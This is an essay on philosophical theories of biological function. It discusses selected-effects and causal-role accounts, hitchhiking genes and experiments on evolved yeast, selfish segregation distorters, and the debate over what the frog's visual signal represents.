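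Millikan's reply resembles Garson's comparison with gold. She offers what she calls a theoretical definition, which describes what a thing turned out to be. Consumption, for example, turned out to be several lung diseases, chiefly tuberculosis. On her view, Harvey recognised the visible signs of function. She compares these signs to the red of litmus paper, which reliably indicates acidity but is not acidity itself.

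A theoretical definition can still be wrong. Millikan mentions that "jade" turned out to name two chemically different minerals, and the things we say have functions might likewise have had no underlying feature in common. She claims that these things, including organs, instincts, tools, words and customs, in fact nearly always have proper functions. She thinks the best defence of the definition is its usefulness in building theories, including her own theory of how thoughts and sentences come to be about things.

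Millikan rejects the search for what people mean by a word, calling it "a squaring of the circle". Neander thinks this is the wrong way to defend the theory, because philosophers of science do need to analyse concepts. But she analyses the concept used by modern biologists. Amundson and Lauder quote her as claiming only that biologists "implicitly understand" a proper function to be an effect for which selection favoured a trait. On her account, Harvey's ignorance is irrelevant for a different reason, which is that he was not a modern biologist, so what he had in mind does not show what they mean.

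Neander's reply depends on how biologists actually talk, and functional anatomists often use "function" with no reference to selection. She could answer that they are using another concept, but then she has analysed only one concept among several. Millikan's reply doesn't depend on usage, though she can't draw much support from usage either. Amundson and Lauder approve of both, but point out that these replies also protect the causal-role theory. If selected-effects theorists can set aside ordinary speech when it conflicts with their theory, causal-role theorists can do the same when critics complain that it sounds odd to say clouds have a function.

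### Principle or patch?

The same point applies to Boorse's cases. They count against Wright because it sounds absurd to give a leak a function, but a theoretical definition is supposed to be acceptable even if a few of its results sound absurd. So if the only argument for requiring copies is that it rules out the leak, the requirement looks ad hoc.

The leak knocks someone out on Monday and is therefore still open on Tuesday, so the cause comes before the effect without any copying. Avoiding backward causation therefore doesn't justify requiring that functional traits be copied. The possibility of malfunction doesn't justify it either. If the gas runs out, the leak can no longer do what kept it open, and a stubborn defender of Wright could call this a malfunction. That sounds wrong, but for the same reason it sounded wrong to give the leak a function in the first place.

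Some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. Like the leak, the enzyme persists by disabling something that would otherwise get rid of it, and it can be very bad for people. Yet few biologists would hesitate to say that breaking down penicillin is its function. One difference is that the enzyme's past effects help to explain how it is built. When bacteria met the drug, those with versions of the enzyme that worked better left more descendants, so the enzymes around today are of the kinds that worked. The leak is still open because it knocks people out, but that doesn't explain the shape of the hole.

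This is a reason for requiring a history in which a thing's effects help to shape it. It is a weaker reason for requiring copies, because effects can also shape a thing through learning. Godfrey-Smith cites the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state in an animal's brain can acquire the function of indicating something through learning. If the state comes to control a movement because it indicates, say, that food is near, then indicating food becomes its function. This fits Wright's definition well, but not a definition that requires earlier copies, since the state may be the first of its kind. Millikan might treat the function as derived from whatever mechanism does the learning. Other selected-effects theorists accept differential retention, in which some items in a population outlast others because of what they do, without being copied. Godfrey-Smith assumes that a definition for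 biology should mention reproduction and selection, but he acknowledges that this makes it less general than Wright's.

### Traits that never had rivals

Copying and competition are also separate requirements. A trait can pass from parents to offspring for millions of years without competing with an alternative. The leak and the rock have no ancestors, so requiring copying is enough to exclude them. Buller argues that etiological theorists had been defending two theories without noticing, and that Millikan had stated both in different places.

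On what Buller calls the weak theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect if the trait is hereditary and earlier instances of it contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors by producing that effect, and so helped the trait to be reproduced. The strong theory adds that at some point there must have been selection for the trait because of this effect, not merely selection of organisms that happened to have it. This requires that some organisms had a different version of the trait, or lacked it, and did worse as a result.

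The rivals must also have lived in a shared environment. Buller points out that if one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair bolted to the floor, this doesn't show that the first person is stronger. Similarly, if every animal with one version of a trait lives in a harsh environment and every animal with the other version lives in a mild one, the difference in their survival may be due to the environments.

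Both the strong and the weak theory rely on Cummins-style analysis. To know what a trait contributed to the fitness of an animal's ancestors, we have to analyse how they survived, found mates and had offspring, and identify the part the trait played. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, had already defined a trait's proper functions as those it is assigned in a Cummins-style analysis that explains the fitness of ancestors. The weak theory allows for malfunction just as the strong one does, because both analyse ancestors whose kidneys or hearts worked.

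Buller prefers the weak theory because he thinks the strong one excludes traits that plainly have functions. Suppose a trait is needed for making sperm, and by chance no mutation ever produced an alternative. It was never selected for, so on the strong theory it has no function. The same is true of a useful trait that became universal through genetic drift (random change in how common a gene is), and of a part that never varied, even though the larger structure containing it did. For example, if ancestral fish had jaws that differed only in their bones, selection may have favoured one kind of jaw without favouring one kind of jaw muscle over another. On the weak theory, the muscles still have functions of their own.

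It is hard to say how common such traits are. Buller cites the biologist John Endler's review of studies of selection in the wild, which found selection on many traits of bodily form, few physiological traits and almost no biochemical ones. Buller thinks the most likely reason is that physiological and biochemical traits vary less. Selection on biochemical traits may also have been missed because enzymes are harder to study in the field than beaks. Even so, a trait that doesn't vary now may have replaced competing variants long ago, and the strong theory requires only that there were such variants at some point.

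A critic might worry that the weak theory counts too many effects as functions. The biologist George Williams discussed flying fish, which have to return to the water because they can't survive in air. Their weight helps them survive by bringing them down, but Williams thought it absurd to call this a biological function when physics makes it inevitable. Buller replies that a trait is hereditary only if genes could make it different, and no gene could make a fish weightless. But genes can change a fish's particular weight, 7.6 pounds in his example, and that weight may have a function if it affects how long the fish glides.

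Godfrey-Smith, arguing against Kitcher, discusses some fruit flies that make a harder case for Buller. The biologist Richard Levins reported that many invertebrates grow faster in warm conditions and end up smaller. Large flies do better in dry places because they lose moisture more slowly. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot areas are humid and the cool areas are dry, so the flies grow large where it helps them. Around Puerto Rico the dry areas are the warm ones, so the flies there are small where they would do better to be large. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the growth pattern does not have the function of protecting the Middle Eastern flies from drying out. He argues that it is an inevitable result of their metabolism and that it suits their habitat only by luck.

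Buller could agree if no gene could change the pattern. But suppose a gene could change it, and the mutation has never happened. The pattern would then be hereditary, and it would have helped the Middle Eastern flies' ancestors to survive, so on the weak theory it would have a function. Yet the flies around Puerto Rico have the same pattern even though it harms them, which suggests that the Middle Eastern flies would have it whether it helped them or not. The trait needed for making sperm is different, because if it had not worked, there would be no descendants to inherit it. So the weak theory is more convincing for traits that a lineage could not have survived without than for traits that only helped, where it seems to matter whether there was ever an alternative.

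## Hitchhiking genes: being selected and being selected for

Even a trait that replaced all its rivals may have done nothing for its bearers, if they inherited it along with something else that did help them. In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober drew the distinction that selected-effects theorists use for such cases, and he illustrated it with one of his son's toys.

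In Sober's description, quoted by the blog Hodges' Model (2017), the toy is a closed cylinder containing a stack of plastic discs, with holes that get smaller from each disc to the next on the way down. When someone shakes the cylinder, the smallest balls end up at the bottom, and these happen to be the only green ones. Shaking the toy selects green balls, but it doesn't select them for being green. A big green ball would have stuck higher up, and a small red one would have reached the bottom.

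Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, applies the same distinction to organisms. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives in the population. There is selection of a trait when the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. Selected-effects theorists need the first definition because only it requires the trait to cause the advantage. If higher average fitness were enough to give a trait a function, any trait that accompanied a useful one would have a function too.

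Sober was replying to Jerry Fodor, who had argued that there are no facts about which traits are selected for unless a mind does the selecting or there are laws about which traits are fitter. Nature has no mind, and Fodor thought there were no such laws, since some animals do well by being big and others by being small. Yet he agreed that the toy, which in his version lets round red marbles fall through round holes, sorts by shape and not colour because of how it works. Sober asks why the ways organisms live and die couldn't likewise determine which traits are selected for. He also thinks there are general laws about fitness, as long as they include the environment. For example, if a population mates at random and sons take as many resources to rear as daughters, there will be selection for having equal numbers of each and against having more daughters. This seems a good reply where one trait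 could have occurred without the other, as size and colour could in the toy, but it is less clear what to say about effects that always occurred together.

### Two variants with the same history

Sober compares the theory of natural selection to physics. Gravity and electric charge produce forces in different ways, but once we know the forces, we can use F = ma to work out how a body will move. Similarly, a trait can raise fitness for many reasons, but once we know how much fitter its bearers are, we can work out how its frequency will change. That calculation uses only the average fitnesses, so we can't use it to identify which trait made the difference.

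Suppose bacteria with variant A of some gene leave 1 + s descendants for every one that other bacteria leave. If A's share of the population is p, its share in the next generation is p(1 + s)/(1 + ps), and the share of the rest is (1 − p)/(1 + ps). Dividing the first share by the second shows that the odds, p/(1 − p), grow by a factor of 1 + s each generation, and so by a factor of (1 + s)^t over t generations.

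If s is 0.05 and A starts at 1 percent, its starting odds are 1 to 99. After 200 generations the odds have grown by a factor of about 17,300, to roughly 175 to 1, so about 99.4 percent of the population has A. Most of the increase comes in the middle, with A reaching 10 percent after 50 generations, 57 percent after 100 and 94 percent after 150.

Now suppose that every bacterium with A also has variant B of a neighbouring gene, that no other bacterium has B, and that the two never separate. B does nothing, but it still rises from 1 percent to 99.4 percent in 200 generations because the bacteria that have it are the same ones that have A. Biologists call this hitchhiking. There is selection of B, since its carriers are fitter on average, but there is selection only for A.

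The frequencies don't show which variant is the hitchhiker. Each row of this table gives a different account of how A and B affect how many descendants a bacterium leaves, but all the rows predict the same frequencies in every generation, up to rounding.

| | A without B | B without A | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A helps | +5% | 0 | +5% |
| Only B helps | 0 | +5% | +5% |
| Both help | +2.5% | +2.5% | +5% |
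| A helps and B harms | +7% | −1.9% | +5% |

In the last row, a harmful variant becomes almost universal because its neighbour more than makes up for the harm.

To choose between the rows, a biologist needs organisms that have one variant without the other. Sexual reproduction can supply them through recombination, in which the two chromosomes of a pair swap stretches of DNA as egg and sperm cells form. If a swap begins at a point between the two genes, A ends up on one chromosome and B on the other. In the laboratory, researchers can also put each variant into the ancestral strain separately and let the altered strain compete with the original. If only A helps and each altered strain starts at 50 percent of its population, after 50 generations the strain with A makes up about 92 percent, while the strain with B is still near 50 percent, apart from chance fluctuations.

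### Sorting the mutations in evolved yeast

Koschwanez, Foster and Murray (2013) used both methods on baker's yeast in *Improved use of a public good*. Yeast cells use an enzyme to break sucrose into two simpler sugars outside the cell, and most of those sugars drift away before the cell can take them in. When both sucrose and cells are scarce, single cells can't grow, but cells in a clump can because they catch some of the sugar their neighbours release.

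The researchers grew ten populations in very dilute sucrose, moving a sample of each into fresh liquid 25 to 35 times. The ancestral yeast lived as single cells and had a defect that raised its mutation rate roughly a hundredfold, to speed up adaptation. A culture took two weeks to turn cloudy with cells at first, and three days by the end. The researchers then studied 12 evolved strains, three from one population and one from each of the others, and found that 11 formed clumps.

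The 12 strains carried 1,521 mutations between them. To find the ones that had helped, Koschwanez and colleagues crossed each strain with its ancestor, which shuffled the mutations among the offspring, and grew a large pool of offspring in dilute sucrose. A mutation that gave a strong advantage should turn up in almost all the survivors, and one that had hitchhiked in about half. They counted a mutation as probably causal if more than 90 percent of the DNA readings from the survivors contained it. Eighty mutations, about one in nineteen, met that threshold.

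They then rebuilt two of the strains by giving the ancestor the mutations that were probably causal, five for one strain and eight for the other. The rebuilt strains formed clumps and quickly displaced the ancestor in dilute sucrose. When the researchers crossed these strains with the ancestor and repeated the test, 12 of the 13 mutations again proved beneficial. The exception had only just passed the first test, at 91 percent. Changing the mutations back in the evolved strains also removed most of the clumping and the advantage.

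This is strong evidence that the 12 mutations helped, but weaker evidence that any particular one of the other 1,441 did not. The rebuilt strains were slightly less fit than the evolved ones, possibly because the test missed mutations with small benefits. A single cross also rarely separates mutations that are close together. The researchers left out nine mutations that were inherited along with a nearby probable cause of the fitness gain, because they were slightly less common among the survivors than that neighbour.

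Another approach is to test single genetic changes without starting from evolved strains. In *High-Throughput Identification of Adaptive Mutations in Experimentally Evolved Yeast Populations*, Payen, Sunshine and colleagues (2016) took yeast strains that each lacked one gene or had extra copies of one, covering nearly the whole genome, and made them compete with one nutrient or another in short supply. Most of the changes made no difference or did harm, but about 500 were beneficial. However, testing changes one at a time could miss those that help only in combination. In one of the strains that Koschwanez and colleagues rebuilt, a set of three mutations reproduced the clumping.

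Hitchhikers can be harmful in practice too. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* (Raynes, Gazzara and Sniegowski, 2011) followed a gene variant that greatly raises the mutation rate. In yeast with two sets of chromosomes, the variant spread in every asexual population and was nearly universal in some after 150 generations. It declined in the matching sexual populations. Recombination should cause such a decline by separating the variant from the useful mutations that carry it along, but Raynes and colleagues found that the variant's immediate harm to fitness was enough to explain the decline by itself.

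Mutators also complicate the distinction between selection for and selection of. Unlike variant B, which had nothing to do with the arrival of variant A, a mutator makes a useful mutation more likely to arise beside it. This effect is part of why the mutator spreads, even though a typical cell is no better off for having it. Whether there is selection for a high mutation rate depends on whether we compare individual cells or lines of descent over many generations. Sober's definition seems to favour comparing cells, because it refers to organisms surviving and reproducing better.

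### What the hitchhiker does now

For a selected-effects theorist, a hitchhiker has no function. This is true even on Buller's weak theory, which doesn't require selection, because the hitchhiker contributed nothing to its ancestors' fitness.

On the causal-role theory, how a hitchhiker spread doesn't affect whether it has a function. A hitchhiker that does nothing contributes to no capacity and so has no function, but many hitchhikers do something. All the evolved yeast strains lost to their ancestor when glucose was plentiful. The rebuilt strains, which had the causal mutations without the hitchhikers, also lost, but less badly in some contests, which suggests that some of the hitchhikers also slow growth in glucose. Someone analysing why the evolved yeast grows poorly there could give those hitchhikers a causal-role function, just as a pathologist could give one to a tumour. If a hitchhiker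 became useful in new surroundings, it would have a causal-role function immediately, but it would gain a selected-effects function only after selection had favoured it for that use.

The two theories do agree about how to investigate the yeast, since even a selected-effects theorist has to begin with a causal-role analysis of the ancestors. But biologists usually have only the descendants to study. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, point out that getting from a causal role to a selected effect requires the further inference that the role has been under selection, which is difficult to prove. Koschwanez and colleagues could make this inference easily because they had set up the selection themselves and kept frozen samples from each stage. Nobody has such a record for most genes, and some DNA may never have been under selection.

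### One gene, several effects

Recombination can separate A from B because they are different stretches of DNA, but it can't separate two effects of a single gene. Buller's example is the polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. If the genes that make it warm also make it heavy, the bears with warm coats are the bears with heavy coats, so the two groups have the same average fitness. Selected-effects theorists want to say there was selection for warm coats but only selection of heavy ones, so that the coat's function is to keep the bear warm.

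Unlike the hitchhiking variant B, which has no function, the coat has both a function and a side effect. The heart likewise has the function of pumping and makes a thumping sound as a side effect. Biologists sometimes call this kind of by-product a spandrel.

Researchers can still separate the effects of one gene if they can find or create conditions in which only one of them matters. For example, several of the evolved yeast strains clumped because a mutation had disabled *ACE2*, a gene that cells need in order to come apart after dividing. Cells in clumps share digested sugar, but clumps might also sink faster, and sinking could conceivably have been the advantage. So Koschwanez and colleagues repeated their test in a liquid that contained the same small amount of sugar already broken down. Clumps can sink just as fast in this liquid, but it has no sucrose to digest. The clumping mutations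 were strongly favoured in sucrose but not in the simpler sugars, so sharing digested sugar is much the better explanation.

Nobody could do this with the ancestors of polar bears, but biologists could compare bears whose coats differ in warmth more than in weight, or measure how much heat a bear loses and how much energy it uses to carry its fur. Such evidence is indirect, but it addresses the right question, which is what each effect did for the animals.

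### Genes that bias their own inheritance

Some genes spread even though they harm their carriers and have no helpful neighbouring gene to carry them along. The best-known example is the fruit fly's segregation distorter, which spreads by killing rival sperm. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, describe it as a group of genes on one chromosome. The main one, a partial duplicate of an ordinary gene, kills only sperm whose chromosome has more than about a hundred copies of a short DNA sequence called *Responder*. The distorter chromosome has too few copies to be vulnerable.

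The distorter therefore depends on linkage. If recombination moved the killing gene onto a chromosome with many copies of *Responder*, the gene would destroy the sperm that carried it. Navarro-Dominguez, Chang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Epistatic selection on a selfish Segregation Distorter supergene* that other linked genes can strengthen the distortion, which creates selection for suppressing recombination. Distorter chromosomes often contain inversions (stretches of DNA that have flipped around), which keep these genes together. Inversions also make it harder for the chromosome to lose harmful mutations, which then hitchhike with the distorter.

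Killing rival sperm benefits a distorter only if the male doesn't lose too many offspring as a result. A father normally passes a given chromosome to half his offspring, so a distorter that reaches all of them gains nothing if he has half as many. In one set of crosses, Chang and colleagues found that distorter males averaged 104 offspring, nearly all of which would have inherited the distorter. Males that also had a strong suppressor, a gene variant that stops the killing, averaged 225, of which about 55 percent would have inherited the distorter. That is roughly 104 copies with the killing and 124 without, so in these crosses the killing seems to have reduced the number of copies passed on. A wild male with sperm to spare might lose fewer offspring. Still, although the distorter occurs in most populations around the world, it makes up less than 10 percent of the chromosomes in any of them.

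Killing rival sperm meets the three usual requirements for being the distorter's function surprisingly well. It helps explain why distorters exist. It isn't a lucky benefit, because earlier distorters spread by doing it. And a distorter can fail to do it, for example when it has lost one of the genes that strengthen the effect.

Selected-effects theorists who deny that killing sperm is the distorter gene's function usually count only effects that help the organism, as Neander does. Godfrey-Smith's condition is broader, since it requires the trait to contribute to the fitness of a larger system that contains it. The gene belongs to a group of linked genes, and killing sperm helps that group to spread, so the condition rules out this function only if the larger system has to be the fly.

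Sober's definition of "selection for" also mentions organisms. Having a distorter doesn't help a male fly reproduce, so there is no selection for it among flies. But if we apply the definition to the sperm inside one male, those with the distorter do better because it kills the others, so there is selection for it at that level. Both are facts about causes and don't depend on anyone's interests. A selected-effects theorist could therefore say that killing rivals is the distorter's function in the competition between chromosomes, though it has no such function in the life of the fly.

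Godfrey-Smith's best argument against saying this is that biologists reserve the word "function" for helpful and constructive traits, but they don't always do so. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) review genes of this kind, which they think are more widespread than biologists used to suppose, and classify them as "functional or pseudogenized", roughly meaning working or broken by mutation. One phrase is weak evidence, though, and the review may be using what Garson calls the minimal sense of "function", which covers whatever activity a structure makes possible, rather than the proper sense, which allows for malfunction.

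The *Spok* genes in the fungus *Podospora*, described by Presgraves and colleagues, provide a stronger case. They produce both a poison and an antidote. The poison spreads to all the developing spores, but the antidote stays in the spores that have the gene, so the others die. It is hard to explain why the antidote stays there unless earlier versions of the genes spread by protecting the spores that carried them. The antidote even passes the organism-level test, since it keeps the spore that carries it alive. The poison passes much less clearly, although the same gene makes both.

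So the restriction to organisms looks like a decision about which selected effects to call functions, and it doesn't follow from the idea of selection for. The decision is reasonable in physiology and medicine, where people want to know how an organism stays alive and what has gone wrong when it doesn't. It is less helpful to a geneticist who wants to know why a distorter exists. A causal-role theorist doesn't need to make this decision. Killing sperm contributes both to the chromosome's capacity to reach more than half of a male's offspring and to the male's poor fertility, and it can be a function relative to either.

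The suppressors look like an easier case, because they help the fly. Among 88 strains from North Carolina whose chromosomes should have been vulnerable, Chang and colleagues found that 74 carried something that weakened the distorter. If these variants spread because they saved sperm, then saving sperm is their function on any selected-effects theory. But suppressors are also common in some populations without distorters, such as one in Texas, so some of them may have spread for another reason. In that case, protecting sperm from the distorter began as a lucky benefit. We can't determine whether this happened from a cross that shows how well a suppressor works today.

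## The frog and the fly: whether selection settles on one function

Koschwanez and colleagues could find out why clumping had helped their yeast because they could give it sugar it didn't need to digest. But it seems that someone could know everything that happened to a frog's ancestors and still not know how to describe what selection favoured.

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move. Where frogs evolved, most such things were flies and other edible insects, so frogs that snapped at them ate well and left more offspring. Some mechanism in the eye and brain sets off the snap. Did selection favour it for detecting flies, for detecting food, or for detecting small, dark, moving things? A frog will also snap at a lead pellet that rolls past. That snap is a mistake if the mechanism's function is to detect food, but not if its function is to detect small, dark, moving things.

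### What sets off the signal

The example comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), in which Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues describe recording the activity of single optic nerve fibres in leopard frogs. They held each frog still in front of a grey metal hemisphere, 14 inches across, and moved objects around the inside with a magnet on the outside.

They found four main kinds of fibre. One responded to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming light. The fourth kind, which they thought the most remarkable, responded to small dark objects. These fibres didn't respond to a change in the general lighting or to a long straight edge. If a small object came into view and stayed there, the fibres kept responding for a long time, but a tenth of a second of darkness ended the response for good. When a fibre's field of view was about 7 degrees wide, a dark square 8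 degrees across produced no response if it came in edge first but a good one if it came in corner first. Objects about half as wide as the field worked best, and jerky movement worked better than smooth movement.

Lettvin and colleagues also waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and these fibres didn't respond. The fibres responded strongly when the researchers moved a fly-sized object across the picture, but not when they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together.

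In "What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain" (1959), Lettvin and his colleagues usually named a fibre after the quality that excited it most, so they called one group of fibres "convexity detectors". They were also tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The first name describes what sets the fibres off, and the second describes what they are useful for. Philosophers have been arguing about those two descriptions ever since.

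Lettvin and colleagues add that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move, and will leap at any object that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one. Their recordings came from motionless frogs, so they show what excites the fibres but not exactly what makes a frog snap. Cells deeper in the brain receive all four kinds of signal, and philosophers are simplifying when they write about "the frog's fly detector".

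Toads are similar. In experiments by the zoologist Jörg-Peter Ewert, they went after a strip of card that moved lengthways, like a worm, but mostly ignored the same strip when it stood on end. Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* describes T5.2 cells in the toad's brain that respond to any worm-like object, whether or not it is prey.

### Two ways to end up with too many functions

Philosophers care about the frog mainly because of teleosemantics, a family of theories that use functions to explain how brain states represent things. Theories of representation that don't use functions have trouble explaining mistakes. If a signal represents whatever causes it, then a pellet that causes the frog's signal is part of what the signal represents, and the frog can never be wrong. Correlation doesn't pick out a single thing for a signal to represent either. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues,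 2026) points out that a visual cortex cell that neuroscientists call an edge detector correlates with edges in the image, boundaries between objects and small elements of texture, so by that standard it represents all three.

Functions seem to help because a part can fail to do what it is for. But if we can't say what the frog's mechanism is for, we can't say when it has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) distinguishes two reasons why the mechanism's function might be indeterminate, one of which is that properties can occur together, so several descriptions fit the same past successes. For example, "it caught flies" and "it caught small, dark, moving things" may describe the same meals.

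The other reason is that a useful trait has a chain of effects. Neander's example is a population of antelopes in which selection favoured a new form of haemoglobin. The new haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let the antelopes move to higher ground. The summer pasture was richer there, so they were better fed, resisted disease and left more offspring. Selection favoured the haemoglobin because it did all of this. Similarly, the frog's mechanism set off a snap, which caught an insect, which fed the frog and helped it survive and reproduce. This problem would remain even if half the small, dark, moving things in the pond were inedible.

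The causes of the signal also form a chain, from the insect to the light it reflects to the pattern on the retina. Dretske discussed marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to their deaths. When this happens, the bacteria's own magnets have failed if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

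### Fodor's argument about coincidence

Fodor stated the problem of co-occurring properties in 1990. He imagined a frog in surroundings where all flies are small, dark and moving, and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies would then help the frog exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things. Fodor concluded that the history of selection fits both descriptions equally well. We can choose to say the mechanism is for detecting flies, but then its function depends on our choice, and so does what the frog's signal represents. That dependence is unacceptable in a theory meant to explain representation by facts about nature.

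One can reply that two properties may always occur together and still have different effects, as size and colour did in Sober's toy. If an ancestral fly had looked the same but contained nothing a frog could digest, the frog would have snapped at it and gained nothing. If the fly had been just as nourishing but had kept still, the frog would have ignored it. Both claims can be true even if neither thing ever happened, because they follow from how frogs' eyes and guts work. The two properties also had different effects in every successful hunt, when light from a moving shape acted on the frog's eye and nutrients later passed into its blood.

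I think this answers Fodor's claim that only our choice of words separates the properties, but it doesn't yield a single function.

 

Ancestral frogs needed flies to be both small, dark and moving, which caused the frogs to snap, and nutritious, which caused the benefit. Even after we separate these two properties, we still have to choose which of two effects in the causal chain is the function.

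The reply does count against the answer "fly". It seems that an equally nourishing beetle of the same size would have triggered the same snap and brought the same benefit. Manolo Martínez nevertheless favours an answer close to "fly". He argues that the signal represents the natural kind that explains why smallness, darkness, movement and food value so often went together. That kind does help explain the frogs' success, but his account fits an animal with one kind of prey better than one that eats many. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that no existing account solves the indeterminacy problem and proposes a version of teleosemantics based on explanation.

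Some properties necessarily occur together. Every closed figure with four straight sides has four corners, so it makes no sense to ask what a frog would have done if a square had kept its corners and lost its sides. Even so, sometimes only one of the two properties causes a response. The dark square excited the fibres when it entered corner first but not when it entered edge first, so they respond to corners and not to straight sides. The researchers could test this because the square was wider than the fibre's field, so they could present a corner or a side by itself.

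In other cases, the two descriptions necessarily apply to the same things. Water is H2O, so if selection favoured a mechanism for finding water, it favoured one for finding H2O. The choice of description then makes no difference to when the animal is mistaken. This is tolerable for a theory of function but more awkward for a theory of human thought, since someone can believe that a glass contains water without believing that it contains H2O. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Mann and Pain (2021) defend teleosemantics against a related objection from Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin.

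### Cutting the chain short

Some effects in the causal chain are easier to rule out as the function than others. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) borrows an idea from Neander and says that a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where the part is not yet broken down. The heart is supposed to pump blood, and thereby to circulate oxygen and keep the animal alive. If blood isn't being pumped, the heart has failed, but a failure to circulate oxygen may be due to the lungs. Similarly, a frog that catches a fly but can't digest it may have nothing wrong with its eyes.

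This rules out survival and reproduction, but the choice between food and small, dark, moving things remains unclear. It depends on whether the part in question is the visual system alone or the whole system that catches prey. Papineau's levels also come from the kind of analysis Cummins described, so a selected-effects theorist who uses them relies on causal roles to choose among the selected effects.

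### What the tongue needs

Millikan calls the frog's visual system the producer of the signal and the mechanism that throws out the tongue its consumer. She starts with the consumer, whose function is to provide the frog with food. She then asks what had to be in front of ancestral frogs when throwing out the tongue did provide food, and her answer is food. Light and retinal images don't qualify because neither feeds a frog. She published this answer in 1991 and returned to the case in a 2024 article, "Teleosemantics and the Frogs".

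On this view, a signal can be wrong most of the time. Papineau, who also explains a signal's meaning by how its consumer uses it, imagines that vervet monkeys give their eagle alarm mainly at clouds and aeroplanes. The call would still mean "eagle", because the monkeys that hear it look up, and looking up is useful only when there is an eagle. Looking up at a false alarm does little harm compared with missing an eagle, which could be fatal. By the same reasoning, a frog that lived among pellets and snapped at them all day could be mistaken nearly every time.

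One difficulty is that the frog's ancestors needed more than food. A fly with a dangerous infection would have done a frog no good, and neither would a healthy fly with a hungry crow beside it. Neander objected that Millikan's theory therefore makes the signal represent something absurdly specific, such as uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of signalling this only if something reaching the eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing did. But a small moving shape carried information about food only because most such shapes were edible, and presumably most were uninfected too. It is hard to see how the reply can rule out "uninfected" as part of what the signal represents without also casting doubt on "food".

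Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to show how far the theory can lead from ordinary judgments. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy being in this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that modern kimu may never have seen a snorf, and that they would eagerly approach a red flag planted in the middle of a crowd of snorf.

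Millikan accepts this consequence. She asks how a tortoise could represent something as food if animals could represent only what affects their senses, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. This is a fair challenge to her rivals, but it shows only that some signals must represent hidden properties, and the frog's signal may not be one of them.

### What the eye can respond to

Neander starts with the system that produces the signal. Ancestral frogs' visual systems produced it in response to small, dark, moving things, and selection favoured this response because such things were often food. But no frog's visual system was sensitive to nutritional value itself, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. On her theory, the signal therefore represents something small, dark and moving.

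Light reflected from the insect also causes the signal, so Neander has to exclude the light. She argues that responding to the light was a means of responding to the insect, and not the other way round. Her theory implies that the kimu's state represents red, as Pietroski wanted, and it fits mainstream theories of vision, which hold that the visual system represents the surface features of things before anything deeper about them.

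The drawback of Neander's theory is that a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases where frogs would still misrepresent things, although some philosophers thought the theory ruled this out. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. These are not small, dark, moving things of the right kind, so the signal is wrong on Neander's theory. Her theory also can't cover every representation, because tomorrow doesn't cause anyone's thoughts about it. She offered the theory only for the senses, which leaves the step from a frog's signal to a person's thoughts unexplained.

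The answers differ about these cases as follows:

| What the frog snaps at | If the signal represents a small, dark, moving thing (Neander) | If it represents food (Millikan) | If it represents a fly (Martínez) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edible fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small, dark, edible beetle | correct | correct | mistaken |
| A lead pellet | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| A hand, after damage to the thalamus | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

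Nicholas Agar combines the first two answers and says the signal represents small, dark, moving food. He would agree with Millikan about all four rows, but disagree about a damaged frog that snapped at a large piece of meat.

Millikan's and Neander's answers are compatible as claims about functions. The visual system can have the function of responding to small, dark, moving things while the tongue mechanism has the function of providing food. When the frog snaps at a pellet, its visual system has performed its function but its tongue mechanism has not, though neither is defective. A sperm that never reaches an egg need not be defective either. The two answers conflict only if the signal between the visual system and the tongue mechanism has to represent exactly one thing.

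### Living with several answers

Some philosophers deny that selection has to settle on one function. Daniel Dennett thinks this indeterminacy is harmless, and Papineau once accepted it for animals without beliefs and desires, though he has since changed his mind. Bergman (2021) compared it to vagueness. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but many people are definitely tall or definitely not. Similarly, the frog's signal is definitely correct about an edible fly and definitely mistaken about a hand, but there may be no fact about whether it is mistaken about a pellet.

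Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, takes back part of the comparison with vagueness, which he concludes is probably a different phenomenon. But he still thinks a theory can assign several contents to one signal, provided it meets the standards we apply to other theories. It has to fit people's judgments about what signals represent, or explain those judgments away. It also has to account for how representations can be mistaken, carry information and help explain behaviour.

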